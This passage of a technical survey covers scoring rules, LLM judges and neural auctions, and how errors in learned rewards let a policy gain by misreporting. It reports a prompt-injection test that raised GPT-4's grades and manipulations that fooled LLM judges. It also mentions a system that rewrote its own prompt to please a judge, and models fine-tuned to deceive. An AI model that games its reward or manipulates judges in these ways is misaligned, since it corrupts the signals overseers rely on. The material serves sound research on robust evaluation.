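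Wu and Hartline assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is across submissions. Their rule treats silence as "I don't know" and scores it as if the reviewer had reported that base rate. Suppose instructors find the fault "the base case is missing" in 20 percent of submissions. The V-shaped scoring rule that Wu and Hartline use, in the form given by Lu and colleagues, then produces the following scores.

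| The review | Score if the fault is there | Score if it is not | Average for a reviewer who has not looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Denies the fault | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who has found the fault loses 0.5 for leaving it out and 1 for denying it, so the rule penalises omission as well as lying. Polished writing doesn't raise the score unless polish is one of the points being scored.

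Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper if the language model reads every review perfectly. Lu and colleagues state a weaker sufficient condition, which they call non-inverting: the probability e that the model reverses a review's statement about any point must be below one half. A reviewer who has found a fault then has an expected score of 1 − e for reporting it, e for denying it and 0.5 for silence, so reporting it is the best choice. The guarantee no longer holds if someone discovers a wording that the model usually reverses.

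A second guarantee holds no matter how well the model reads reviews. A reviewer who has not looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than "I don't know", whatever she writes. Even if she tricks the model into misreading her review, the result is still some fixed set of entries. Because she has no information about this submission, a proper rule gives those entries an expected score no higher than that of the base rates. The guarantee does not cover a reviewer who has read the homework and exploits the model's errors.

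Wu and Hartline compared this with simply asking GPT-4 to grade the reviews. They added an instruction to the end of each review telling GPT-4 to give a slightly higher score. In three university classes, grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

A proper rule's scores can still differ from those of the people whose judgment it is meant to replace. Lu and colleagues therefore search among proper rules for the one that best fits the instructor's scores. For each point, the rule consists of six numbers, one for every combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. They choose the numbers that minimise squared error while keeping honesty optimal. The fitted rule's scores correlated at 0.717 with the instructor's, compared with 0.294 for the better of two unfitted versions of Elicitation GPT. In one assignment they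 examined, the fitted rule gave little weight to clarity and more to the correctness of the solution.

Both methods need a reference answer, which a typical reward model lacks, and enough similar tasks to estimate base rates. The assumption that a respondent either knows the answer or doesn't is also restrictive for language models, because their honest answer is often that something is likely.

### Testing text scores for manipulation

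Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested a range of methods that score an answer against a reference. They call a method statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings, and strategically aligned if it resists changes to the text that add no relevant information.

Xu and colleagues tested strategic alignment in two ways on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Degradations remove or corrupt content, for example by deleting every other sentence, and should lower the score. Manipulations are meant to raise the score without adding content, such as by appending filler, rephrasing the text or making every claim sound stronger.

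LLM judges, which are language models asked directly for a score, agreed most closely with human ratings on all four datasets that had them. They were also easy to manipulate. Across four judges, manipulations significantly raised the scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, even though the judges had a reference answer to compare with.

Some of these failures are rewards for style, since rephrasing an honest report or adding filler doesn't make it dishonest. Changing the opinions in a review is closer to a misreport. For GPT-5-mini, which had the highest correlation with human ratings on three of the four datasets, 14 of the 19 successful manipulations changed opinions.

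The judges also rewarded some answers that were likely to omit information. Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write replacements from limited context, such as a question alone or the opening of a news story. On a set of medical questions, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored these replacements more than a standard deviation higher than the originals. Part of that increase may be deserved, because a capable model's fresh answer could be better than the original.

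Xu and colleagues designed the method that did best overall. It splits the reference into separate statements and asks a language model whether the answer supports each one. The score is the share of statements the answer supports in its own reference minus the average share it supports in references from unrelated tasks. An answer that supports 60 percent of the statements in its own reference and 10 percent of those in unrelated ones scores 0.5. Generic praise that supports 20 percent of each scores zero.

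None of the 30 manipulations significantly raised this score, and it missed only 3 of 37 degradations. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 of the manipulation tests when it acted as a judge, so the improvement came from the score's design. But the score agreed less with people than the best judges did, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.47 compared with 0.32 to 0.63.

Resistance to manipulation means little without the other tests. A version that compared whole texts instead of statements also had no manipulation failures, but it missed 15 of the 37 degradations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the scores can also hide small gains.

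The score in their method estimates mutual information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about the reference. Rewriting an answer without new information about the task can't increase the true mutual information. If the expected score is always within δ of the true value, such a rewrite can gain at most 2δ: δ from overestimating the new answer and δ from underestimating the old one. The method is then epsilon-incentive compatible for these manipulations, with epsilon equal to 2δ.

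The difficulty is that δ has to hold for every manipulated text, including strange ones that the language model may misjudge. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations. They call for tests in which an adversary searches for new ones, since a model trained to maximise a score may learn tricks that are not on any list.

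## How reward errors become gains from misreporting

A learned reward is never exactly the reward its designers wanted. If the intended reward was incentive compatible, any gain from misreporting must come from errors in the learned reward. The gain depends on how large those errors are and which reports they over-reward.

### The 2δ bound

Let S be a reward that is exactly incentive compatible and R a learned reward that approximates it. Write S(s) and R(s) for what an agent expects to earn from report s, given what it knows, and e(s) = R(s) − S(s) for the error. If t is the truthful report, the gain from reporting s instead is

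R(s) − R(t) = [S(s) − S(t)] + [e(s) − e(t)]

The first bracket is never positive, because S is incentive compatible. If every error lies between −δ and δ, the second bracket is at most 2δ, so no misreport can gain more than 2δ. This is the same limit given earlier for Xu and colleagues' mutual-information score. The gain reaches it only if S gives the misreport the same reward as the truth.

The same reasoning works for tasks with many steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that if a change of policy raises the learned reward by some amount, it raises the true reward by at least that amount minus 2Hδ, where H is the number of steps and δ is the largest error per step. When the true reward is incentive compatible, switching to misreporting can't raise it, so the switch can raise the learned reward by at most 2Hδ. If δ is 0.01, this limit is 0.02 for one step and 2 for a hundred steps.

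The more heavily a reward penalizes misreports, the less a forecaster can gain from errors in it. Under the Brier score, a report at distance d from her belief lowers her expected score by d², so with errors of up to δ she can gain at most 2δ − d². If δ is 0.02, only reports within 0.2 of her belief can increase her expected reward.

The formula contains only the difference between two errors, so an error that is the same for every report cancels out. If the learned reward is 5 too high everywhere, the 2δ bound is 10 but the gain is zero. A tighter bound is the largest error minus the smallest, which is never more than 2δ and is zero for a constant error. *STARC* (2023) takes a similar approach to comparing whole reward functions. It defines distances that are zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order, and proves that these distances bound the worst-case loss of true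 reward from above and below.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers can't check a reward model on every possible answer, so they test it on a sample and report the average error. This is a much weaker assurance than checking every answer. Suppose forecasters report probabilities to four decimal places, which allows about 10,000 possible reports. The learned reward equals the Brier score, except that it gives the report 0.8000 an extra 1 point. The average error over all reports is 0.0001.

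A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 gives up 0.01 by reporting 0.8 and collects the extra 1, for a gain of 0.99. Even a forecaster who is certain it will stay dry gives up only 0.64 and gains 0.36. The best report is 0.8 for everyone, so the reports no longer contain information about the weather. If beliefs are uniformly distributed, the average gain is 0.83. The gain is this large even though the error affects few of the possible reports, because the agent chooses which report to make.

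Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result of this kind. They measure a reward model's mean squared error, v, on answers that a base policy writes. They then ask how much true reward a method that selects answers with this model must lose compared with some better policy. The loss depends on the coverage, C. To calculate it, take each answer's probability under the better policy, divide by its probability under the base policy, and average the result over the better policy's answers. For every selection method, there are cases in which the loss is at least

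¼ √(C × v)

When v is 0.0001 and C is 10,000, that is 0.25. C is large when the base policy rarely writes the answers that matter, so errors on those answers barely affect the average. This loss is in true reward and a gain from misreporting is in learned reward, but the same rare errors can cause both.

More searching makes such errors easier to find. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the base policy makes every report in the forecasting example equally often, ten draws include the over-rewarded one about 0.1 percent of the time. With 4,096 draws, the number Sharma and colleagues used to find persuasive sycophantic answers, they include it 34 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues show that the loss from best-of-N can grow in proportion to √(N × v). In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell,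 while the reward model's scores kept rising.

The search can happen without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that revised its own prompt to score higher with a judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

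One remedy is to check the reward on the answers that optimisation will favour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a judge that developers correct with a limited number of expert labels before training against it. They prove that

Loss of true reward ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error

where β is the strength of optimisation. The variance is over the distribution from which the labelled answers come, and it ignores constant errors. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the policies that training might produce and its probability in that distribution. It becomes very large if training favours answers that the experts almost never see.

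Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore draw the answers to label from a policy already trained against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer answers. They compare this with labelling the base policy's answers, using a simple model in which each label corrects the judge on only one answer. Suppose the base policy writes a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and there are 100 equally likely bad answers, all of which the judge overrates. By their formulas, there is a 95 percent probability that even 700,000 labels on the base policy's answers would leave enough errors for strong optimisation to favour bad answers. About 1,500 labels on answers drawn by their method would correct every error with the same probability.

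Training does not always find a rare error. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient training, which makes answers more or less probable according to their rewards. They prove, for a simplified policy, that wrong rewards barely affect the outcome if the initial probability of the affected answers is below a threshold. This threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. A short training run can therefore fail to reveal that a reward has a large epsilon.

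### When the bound is too pessimistic

The 2δ bound can also greatly overstate the gain. Suppose a judge recognises every true claim but marks a random 10 percent of false claims as true, and the Brier score uses the judge's labels. A forecaster who believes that a claim is true with probability p expects the judge to mark it true with probability p + 0.1(1 − p). That is her best report, because the Brier score rewards an honest forecast of whatever label it uses. The report is 0.1(1 − p) above her belief, and it gains the square of that distance:

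Gain = [0.1(1 − p)]²

| Belief that the claim is true | Best report | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.0001 |

Epsilon is therefore 0.01. To apply the general bound, consider a false claim. The judge's mistakes change the expected score of a report q by 0.1(2q − 1), which runs from −0.1 at q = 0 to 0.1 at q = 1. So δ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, twenty times epsilon. A forecaster who knows the claim is false could gain the full 0.2 from the mistakes only by reporting 1, which would lower her true score by 1. Reporting 0.1 instead of 0 gains her 0.02 from the mistakes and lowers her true score by 0.01. The ratio of the bound to the largest gain grows as the judge improves. With a 1 percent error rate, the bound is 0.02 and the largest gain is 0.0001.

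This result depends on the mistakes being random. Suppose instead that 10 percent of false claims come with a citation, and the judge always accepts those. The error rate is the same, but a forecaster who has noticed the pattern knows what the label will be. For a false claim with a citation, an honest report of 0 earns 0 and a report of 1 earns 1, so the gain from misreporting is 1 instead of 0.01.

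A judge's error rate is therefore not enough to estimate epsilon, which also depends on whether the errors favour dishonest answers over honest ones and whether the policy can tell where they occur. A reward model that overrates long answers creates no incentive to lie if honest and dishonest answers can be equally long, but one that overrates confident answers lets a policy raise its reward by hiding its doubts. Errors that give a lie too little reward reduce the gain from lying. Shang and colleagues similarly find that a wrong reward below the policy's initial average usually does no harm, because training seldom moves a policy towards answers with such low rewards. It can do harm if the answer was among the best available.

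### Correcting for label noise

A designer who knows how often the judge errs can remove the bias from the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a technique for training classifiers on noisy labels. Let a be the probability that the judge marks a true claim as false, and b the probability that the judge marks a false claim as true. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the scores that report q would earn for a true and a false claim, the corrected scores are

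Claim marked true: [(1 − b) S(q, 1) − a S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)
Claim marked false: [(1 − a) S(q, 0) − b S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

For the judge with random errors, a is 0 and b is 0.1. The score for a claim marked true stays at S(q, 1), and the score for a claim marked false becomes [S(q, 0) − 0.1 S(q, 1)]/0.9. If the claim is false, the judge marks it false 90 percent of the time and true 10 percent of the time, so the forecaster's score averages S(q, 0). Her expected score is the same as with perfect labels, so the gain of 0.01 disappears.

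The correction makes the score noisier because it divides the gap between the two possible scores by 1 − a − b. If a judge errs 45 percent of the time in each direction, the gap becomes ten times wider, and it takes many more forecasts to average out the noise. When a and b add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the truth, so no correction is possible.

An inaccurate estimate of the noise restores part of the gain from misreporting. If the designer thinks b is 0.05 when it is 0.1, the best report is about 0.053(1 − p) above the belief, and the largest gain is 0.0028. Halving the error in the estimate of b cuts epsilon by almost three quarters, because the gain depends on the square of the distance between the report and the belief.

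Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the noise when the only labels are other participants' answers. Three people answer each yes-or-no question. The designer counts how often one of them says yes, how often two say yes together and how often all three do. If people err independently, these frequencies determine the error rates, provided the designer also knows whether "yes" or "no" is the true answer to most of the questions. Without knowing this, the designer could not distinguish honest answers from the case where every true answer is reversed and everyone reports the opposite of what they believe.

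With N participants and K questions, the estimates have an error of order 1/N + √(log K / K). The most a participant can gain by misreporting a probability is then at most of the same order. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.21 for 100 questions and 0.03 for 10,000. For yes-or-no answers, honesty becomes strictly optimal once N and K are large enough, because the only alternative is to reverse the answer, which lowers the reward by more than a small error in the score can raise it. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using this method in a project on whether research findings replicate, with the participants' own predictions providing the estimated truth and its error rates.

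The guarantee assumes that a participant's errors are independent of other people's given the true answer, and that each person's error rates and reporting strategy are the same on every question. Shared misconceptions violate the first assumption. If everyone else believes a popular falsehood, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the method may leave their label almost uncorrected. A forecaster who knows the popular belief is false and can predict the label then gains close to 1 by reporting it anyway. The correction also doesn't help with the judge who accepts any false claim with a citation, because it leaves the score for a claim marked true unchanged, so the gain is still 1.

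### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Peer prediction dispenses with labels altogether. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what other participants said, on the theory that people who know the truth can anticipate others' answers, including their mistakes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the idea to language models. Each comparison has three roles. A source gives the answer to be scored, a target gives another answer to the same question, and an expert, which can be a much smaller model, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

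log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the expert supplies both probabilities. The method adds up these scores over all targets and experts. In one example, about a rule of evidence in law, the target's answer had a log-probability of −309.0 before the expert saw the source's answer and −325.4 afterwards. The source's answer had made the prediction worse, and it scored −16.4.

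If all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, everyone being honest is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. The expected score of an honest answer is its mutual information with the target's answer, and distorting the answer can't increase that information. For the same reason, no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

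Some misreports may score as well as the truth, however. If everyone swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure of mutual information, but there too, a consistent relabelling of the possible answers scores as well as the truth against an honest peer. Chen and colleagues prove that their learning procedure nevertheless converges to a truthful equilibrium.

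Real models do not share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues' second theorem covers participants and experts whose priors differ but come from the same population. With enough of both, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which a participant gains at most epsilon by lying while the others are honest. The number of experts required grows roughly as 1/epsilon², so halving epsilon takes about four times as many. The theorem also requires limits on how far the priors can disagree.

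To test the method as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy below its original 50.8 percent. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
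|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Asking the same small model or a judge with seven billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well. The repair recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy, and the original model remained better in all three cases.

Other experiments compared honest and deceptive answers from copies of the same model. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a seven-billion-parameter model higher on 78.5 percent of questions. Qiu and colleagues report that resistance to deception improves as participants become larger relative to the expert. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100.

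Size ratio is only a partial explanation. The honest copy's success rate was highest, at 80.6 percent, when a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It was lowest, at 44.3 percent, when a 3-billion-parameter expert scored a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger experts also did badly at identifying correct answers. The correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while for direct judges of the same sizes it rose from −0.02 to 0.24. A designer would need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert.

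The equilibrium guarantee covers one participant who lies while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when more participants lie, using groups of four. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, they also changed one participant's answer while keeping the others fixed, which directly measures the gain from misreporting. Honest answers scored higher overall even when three of the four participants were deceptive.

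Misreporting can raise a participant's expected reward when the experts' beliefs are inaccurate. In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, a US college admission test: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and the people who set the test got it wrong. Suppose a participant knows the answer is 4, and that when the source knows this, the target will answer 3 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3. An expert with accurate beliefs would predict those probabilities after reading "4", and would predict 3 with probability 0.85 after reading "3". The participant then expects to lose 0.07 by answering 3 instead of 4. But if the expert assumes that any target will repeat the source's answer with probability 0.9, the participant expects to gain 0.88 by answering 3,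 because the target will probably say 3 too.

Peer prediction also gives a participant no reason to reveal something that only they know, because it can't help predict anyone else's answer. Leaving it out doesn't lower their reward, and raises it if mentioning it would confuse the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows, and they give the same advice against collusion. They describe both remedies as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions.

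## Measuring the gain when reports are numbers

When reports are numbers, an evaluator can replace the truthful number with others and compare the rewards. Researchers have developed this method most fully for auctions. They can use data to estimate the gain from misreporting with a known margin of error, and for small auctions they can prove that no misreport earns more than a given amount.

### Estimating the gain from samples

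Much earlier work assumed that the designer knows the distribution of bidders' values. Balcan and colleagues assume only that the designer has a sample from it. For example, an advertising exchange that runs second-price auctions already has a record of honest bids. It could use them to predict how much bidders would gain by bidding below their values if it switched to first-price rules.

The estimate starts with one true value t and one report s. For each of N sampled sets of rival values, the evaluator calculates what a bidder with value t earns by reporting s and subtracts what she earns by reporting t. The average of these differences is the estimated gain for that pair. The evaluator repeats the calculation for other pairs and keeps the largest average:

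Estimate = max over t and s of (1/N) Σ [u(t, s, zⱼ) − u(t, t, zⱼ)]

where zⱼ is the jth sampled set of rival values. This is the ex interim gain, with an average over samples in place of the true expectation.

The average for a single pair converges quickly as N grows. But the estimate is the highest of a huge number of averages, and a pair can have the highest average because the sample happened to favor it. How much this matters depends on how varied the payoffs are, which pseudo-dimension measures. Suppose we give each of a few sampled sets a payoff threshold, and for every possible pattern of payoffs above and below the thresholds, some choice of t and s produces that pattern. The pseudo-dimension d is the largest number of sampled sets for which this can happen. For a first-price auction of one item, d is only 2, however many bidders there are. For an auction in which bidders can bid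 on any bundle of items, Balcan and colleagues prove an upper limit on d that more than doubles with each extra item.

With n agents and probability 1 − δ, the true gain exceeds the estimate by at most

2√[(2d/N) ln(eN/d)] + 2√[ln(2n/δ)/(2N)]

For d = 10, N = 100,000, one agent and 95 percent confidence, the first term is 0.090 and the second is 0.009, so the margin is about 0.10, which is wide for payoffs that run from −1 to 1. An estimated gain of 0.02 would show only that the true gain is probably below 0.12. Cutting the margin to 0.01 would take about 14 million samples. The first-price auction, with d = 2, has a margin of about 0.05 with the same 100,000 samples.

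### Choosing which misreports to try

This margin assumes that the evaluator has checked every pair of true value and report, which is impossible when values are continuous. Balcan and colleagues give two ways to choose a finite set of pairs to check instead, called a cover.

One is a greedy procedure. Each pair has a list of N gains, one for each sample. The procedure picks any pair and sets aside all those whose lists differ from its own by no more than a fixed tolerance on average. It repeats this with the remaining pairs until none are left. Every pair is then close to one of the chosen pairs, so checking only those adds no more than the tolerance to the error. This works for any kind of report, but each round requires finding a remaining pair or showing that none exists, which can be hard. The number of chosen pairs may also be enormous. For a first-price auction with 1,000 samples and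 a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is about 10²⁰.

The simpler way is an evenly spaced grid, and Balcan and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a first-price auction. A bidder values the item at 1, so an honest bid earns her nothing, and her gain from misreporting is whatever she earns by bidding less. The sample contains four rival bids, which in one case are spread out at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and in the other are bunched between 0.775 and 0.85. The grid has five points.

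| Her bid | Average profit, rival bids spread out | Average profit, rival bids bunched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best bid off the grid | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Against the spread-out bids, a bid just above 0.4 wins half the time at a profit of almost 0.6, for an average profit of about 0.30. The best bid on the grid averages 0.25. Against the bunched bids, a bid just above 0.85 always wins and earns about 0.15, but no bid on the grid earns anything, because 0.75 never wins and 1 leaves no profit. The best bid on a grid of 101 points would earn 0.14.

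A bidder's profit jumps whenever her bid passes a rival's, and the grid becomes inaccurate when many jumps fall between two neighbouring points. Balcan and colleagues call payoffs dispersed if few jumps are close together. Suppose the grid spacing is w, at most k of the N samples have a jump within w of any one point, and the payoff changes at a rate of at most L between jumps. The grid then adds at most 4Lw + 8k/N to the error. In an auction, the auctioneer never sees the bidder's true value, but the jumps depend on the rivals' bids and not on that value, so a single check of the jumps covers every possible true value.

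If no narrow range of values is too likely, a grid spacing of about 1/√N is fine enough for N samples, and the error from the grid shrinks roughly at the same rate. With 100,000 samples, the grid has around 316 possible values and 100,000 pairs of values, which a computer can check easily. A bidder who reports ten numbers instead of one has about 10²⁵ possible reports at the same spacing.

Balcan and colleagues leave out ex post gains because a sample can miss the rare cases that determine them. Suppose a misreport earns an extra 1 only when a rival's value falls in a range that comes up once in a million auctions. A sample of 100,000 auctions will miss that range about 90 percent of the time. Missing it hardly affects the estimate of the ex interim gain, to which the range contributes only a millionth, but it hides an ex post gain of 1.

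### Auctions run by neural networks

These guarantees apply to auctions with simple written rules. A neural network can also run an auction, with rules determined by its weights. Researchers turned to networks because the best rules are hard to find by hand. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which incentive-compatible auction earns the most from a single item, but the case of two items and two bidders had no general solution for decades. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the best auctions for several items may need large menus or delicate randomisation.

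*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, the best-known design. The network takes in everyone's bids and outputs each bidder's payment and probability of winning each item. Its structure guarantees that each item goes to at most one bidder, and that an honest bidder never pays more than the expected value to her of what she wins. It does not guarantee incentive compatibility, which the network has to learn in training.

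Training therefore includes a misreport search. For a sampled set of values, the search starts from some bid and calculates how the bidder's payoff would change if each number in the bid rose slightly. It then moves the bid a short way in the direction that raises her payoff fastest:

new bid = old bid + γ × (gradient of her payoff with respect to the bid)

where γ sets the size of the step. After a number of steps, her payoff minus what honesty would have earned is the estimated regret. In the version that Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020) describe in *ProportionNet*, which adds fairness constraints to RegretNet, the search takes 25 steps in each round of training and 1,000 in testing. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

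−revenue + Σ λᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ regretᵢ)²

where λᵢ is a weight for bidder i that keeps rising as long as her regret is above zero. The search finds lies that pay, and training changes the auction so that they stop paying.

This formula gives expected regret, which was too strict a measure for weather forecasts. It suits auctions better because rules such as Vickrey's make honest bidding the best choice whatever the others bid, so expected regret can be zero.

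RegretNet recovered essentially all the optimal multi-item auctions that theorists had derived, and it scaled to five bidders and ten items. An older method divides values into bins and solves for the best rules by linear programming. With two bidders, three items and five bins per item, the older method took 69 hours, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine hours.

Dütting and colleagues also prove that an auction with low regret on a large enough training sample will have low regret on new values from the same distribution. The theorem concerns the true regret on the sample, but gradient ascent may underestimate it, because it can stop at a bid that is better than nearby bids and worse than a more distant one.

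### Proving that no misreport earns more

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calculates the maximum exactly instead of searching for it. Its networks consist mostly of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we fix which units pass on their input and which output zero, the bidder's payoff is a simple enough function of her bid to maximise exactly. An integer program gives each unit a yes-or-no variable and divides the problem into cases. For each group of cases, the solver calculates an upper limit on the payoff and discards the group if the limit is no higher than the best payoff found so far. When no cases remain, the solver has certified that the best payoff found is the true maximum.

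RegretNet needed several changes before this could work. It turned the network's output into probabilities and payments using smooth curves, which an integer program can't represent exactly. Curry and colleagues replaced them with functions made of straight pieces. RegretNet also calculates a payment by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the bid, and the solver handles such products slowly. One of the new designs therefore has the network set the payment directly and relies on a training penalty to keep it from overcharging honest bidders. The researchers also pushed units toward staying always on or always off, because a unit that never switches needs no yes-or-no variable.

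They trained small networks, with one or two hidden layers of 128 units, on 600,000 sets of values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then ran a 1,000-step gradient search on 3,000 new sets and calculated certificates for another 1,000 sets. The table gives averages, which cover only the first bidder when there are two.

| Auction | Design | Gain found by search | Certified gain | Share found | Seconds per certificate |
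|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Payment cap built in | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% | 25.6 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Same, with steadier units | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% | 7.2 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Steadier units, cap left to training | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% | 0.03 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Payment cap built in | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% | 13.9 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Same, with steadier units | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% | 5.8 |
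| 2 bidders, 2 items | Steadier units, cap left to training | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% | 5.5 |

Gradient search found between 53 and 84 percent of the certified gain. The two averages come from different random sets of values, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. All the certified averages are below 1 percent of the most a bidder can earn, which is 2, but a few sets of values have a gain of about 0.1, several times the average.

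The networks' revenue was another sign that they were not exactly incentive compatible. With one bidder and two items, no incentive-compatible auction can earn more than 0.55 on average, but the networks earned 0.57 to 0.59 when the bidder was honest.

Each certificate covers every possible misreport, but only for one set of true values. Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random sets, so they could still have missed a large gain that occurs only for rare values. Computing time rises steeply with the number of items, because each item adds a number to the bid. With three bidders, an average certificate took 5 seconds for two items and 72 seconds for three. Extra bidders add less time, because the solver varies only one bidder's report at a time.

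### Better searches for larger auctions

For auctions with many items, researchers still depend on searches, which vary widely in quality. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several networks that followed RegretNet, including ALGnet, which treats training as a game between the auctioneer and a misreporting bidder, and RegretFormer, which uses attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. The paper compared the published evaluations with a stronger search for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1.

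| Network | Original search | Regret it found | Regret the stronger search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 starting bids, 2,000 steps each | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 300 starting bids, 300 steps each | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 1 starting bid, 1,000 steps | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

Retesting confirmed RegretNet's reported regret but showed that RegretFormer's was too low by a factor of 70. Much of that gap appeared when You and colleagues evaluated RegretFormer with ALGnet's search settings, which use more starting bids and smaller steps. They found a regret of 0.144. RegretFormer had also reported the highest revenue of the three, 6.18 compared with about 5.5 for the others. You and colleagues conclude that it probably earned the extra revenue by giving up incentive compatibility.

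You et al. first search for profitable misreports by changing the bid on one item at a time and keeping the others truthful. With ten items and 1,000 levels for each, this takes 10,000 bids, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The best of these bids is itself a misreport, so its gain can't exceed the true maximum. For ALGnet this check gave 0.0022, which proved that the published 0.0016 was too low. You et al. then start gradient ascent from the best single-item misreports and from a bid that combines them all. For RegretFormer they also start from random bids.

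On ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, the new method took 1.2 hours and found a regret of 0.00525. Ordinary gradient ascent with 1,000 random starting bids took 217 hours to reach 0.00524. In auctions with two items, where it was possible to try every combination, the new method came within 0.00001 of the true regret. The true regret for ten items is unknown, so agreement between the two searches is the best evidence available.

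*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) studies how a trained auction network's internal features represent the economic situation and how altering those features changes allocations, payments and incentives. This kind of analysis complements certificates but does not replace them.

### Auctions in which lying cannot pay

A designer can avoid measuring the gain by choosing a form of auction in which honesty is always best. Usually, this means offering each bidder a menu of options with prices, which may depend on the other bids but not on her own, and giving her the option that is best for her according to her bid. In a second-price auction, the menu is to take the item at the highest rival bid or to take nothing and pay nothing. Her bid can't change the menu, so misreporting can't get her a better option. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that every auction in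 which honesty is always best can take this form.

With several bidders, two may choose the same item. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this with prices. A neural network generates the menus, and its training penalises clashes. Integer programs then raise the prices of any options that would still clash, until each bidder prefers one that is available. Scaling back the bidders' shares afterwards would not work, because what one bidder received would then depend on another's choice, which depends on the first bidder's own report.

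The integer programs check only a grid of values, so two bidders' choices could still conflict between grid points. Wang and colleagues calculate how fast the network's menus can change between points, and make the available option better by a safety margin large enough to cover that change. This gives exact incentive compatibility, whereas Balcan and colleagues, who faced the same problem with their grid, got an estimate with an error. GemNet handles up to eight bidders and ten items and earns slightly less than RegretNet, whose revenue comes partly from small violations of incentive compatibility.

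Later designs apply the same principle to other problems. *BundleFlow* (2025) creates menus for auctions in which bidders value combinations of items. *MenuNet* (2026) assigns students to schools, using a network that builds each student's menu from the other students' preferences. *MIRT* (2026) uses a related idea for auctions that arrange a whole feed of content. It fixes the set of possible outcomes before looking at the bids and charges payments that generalise Vickrey's.

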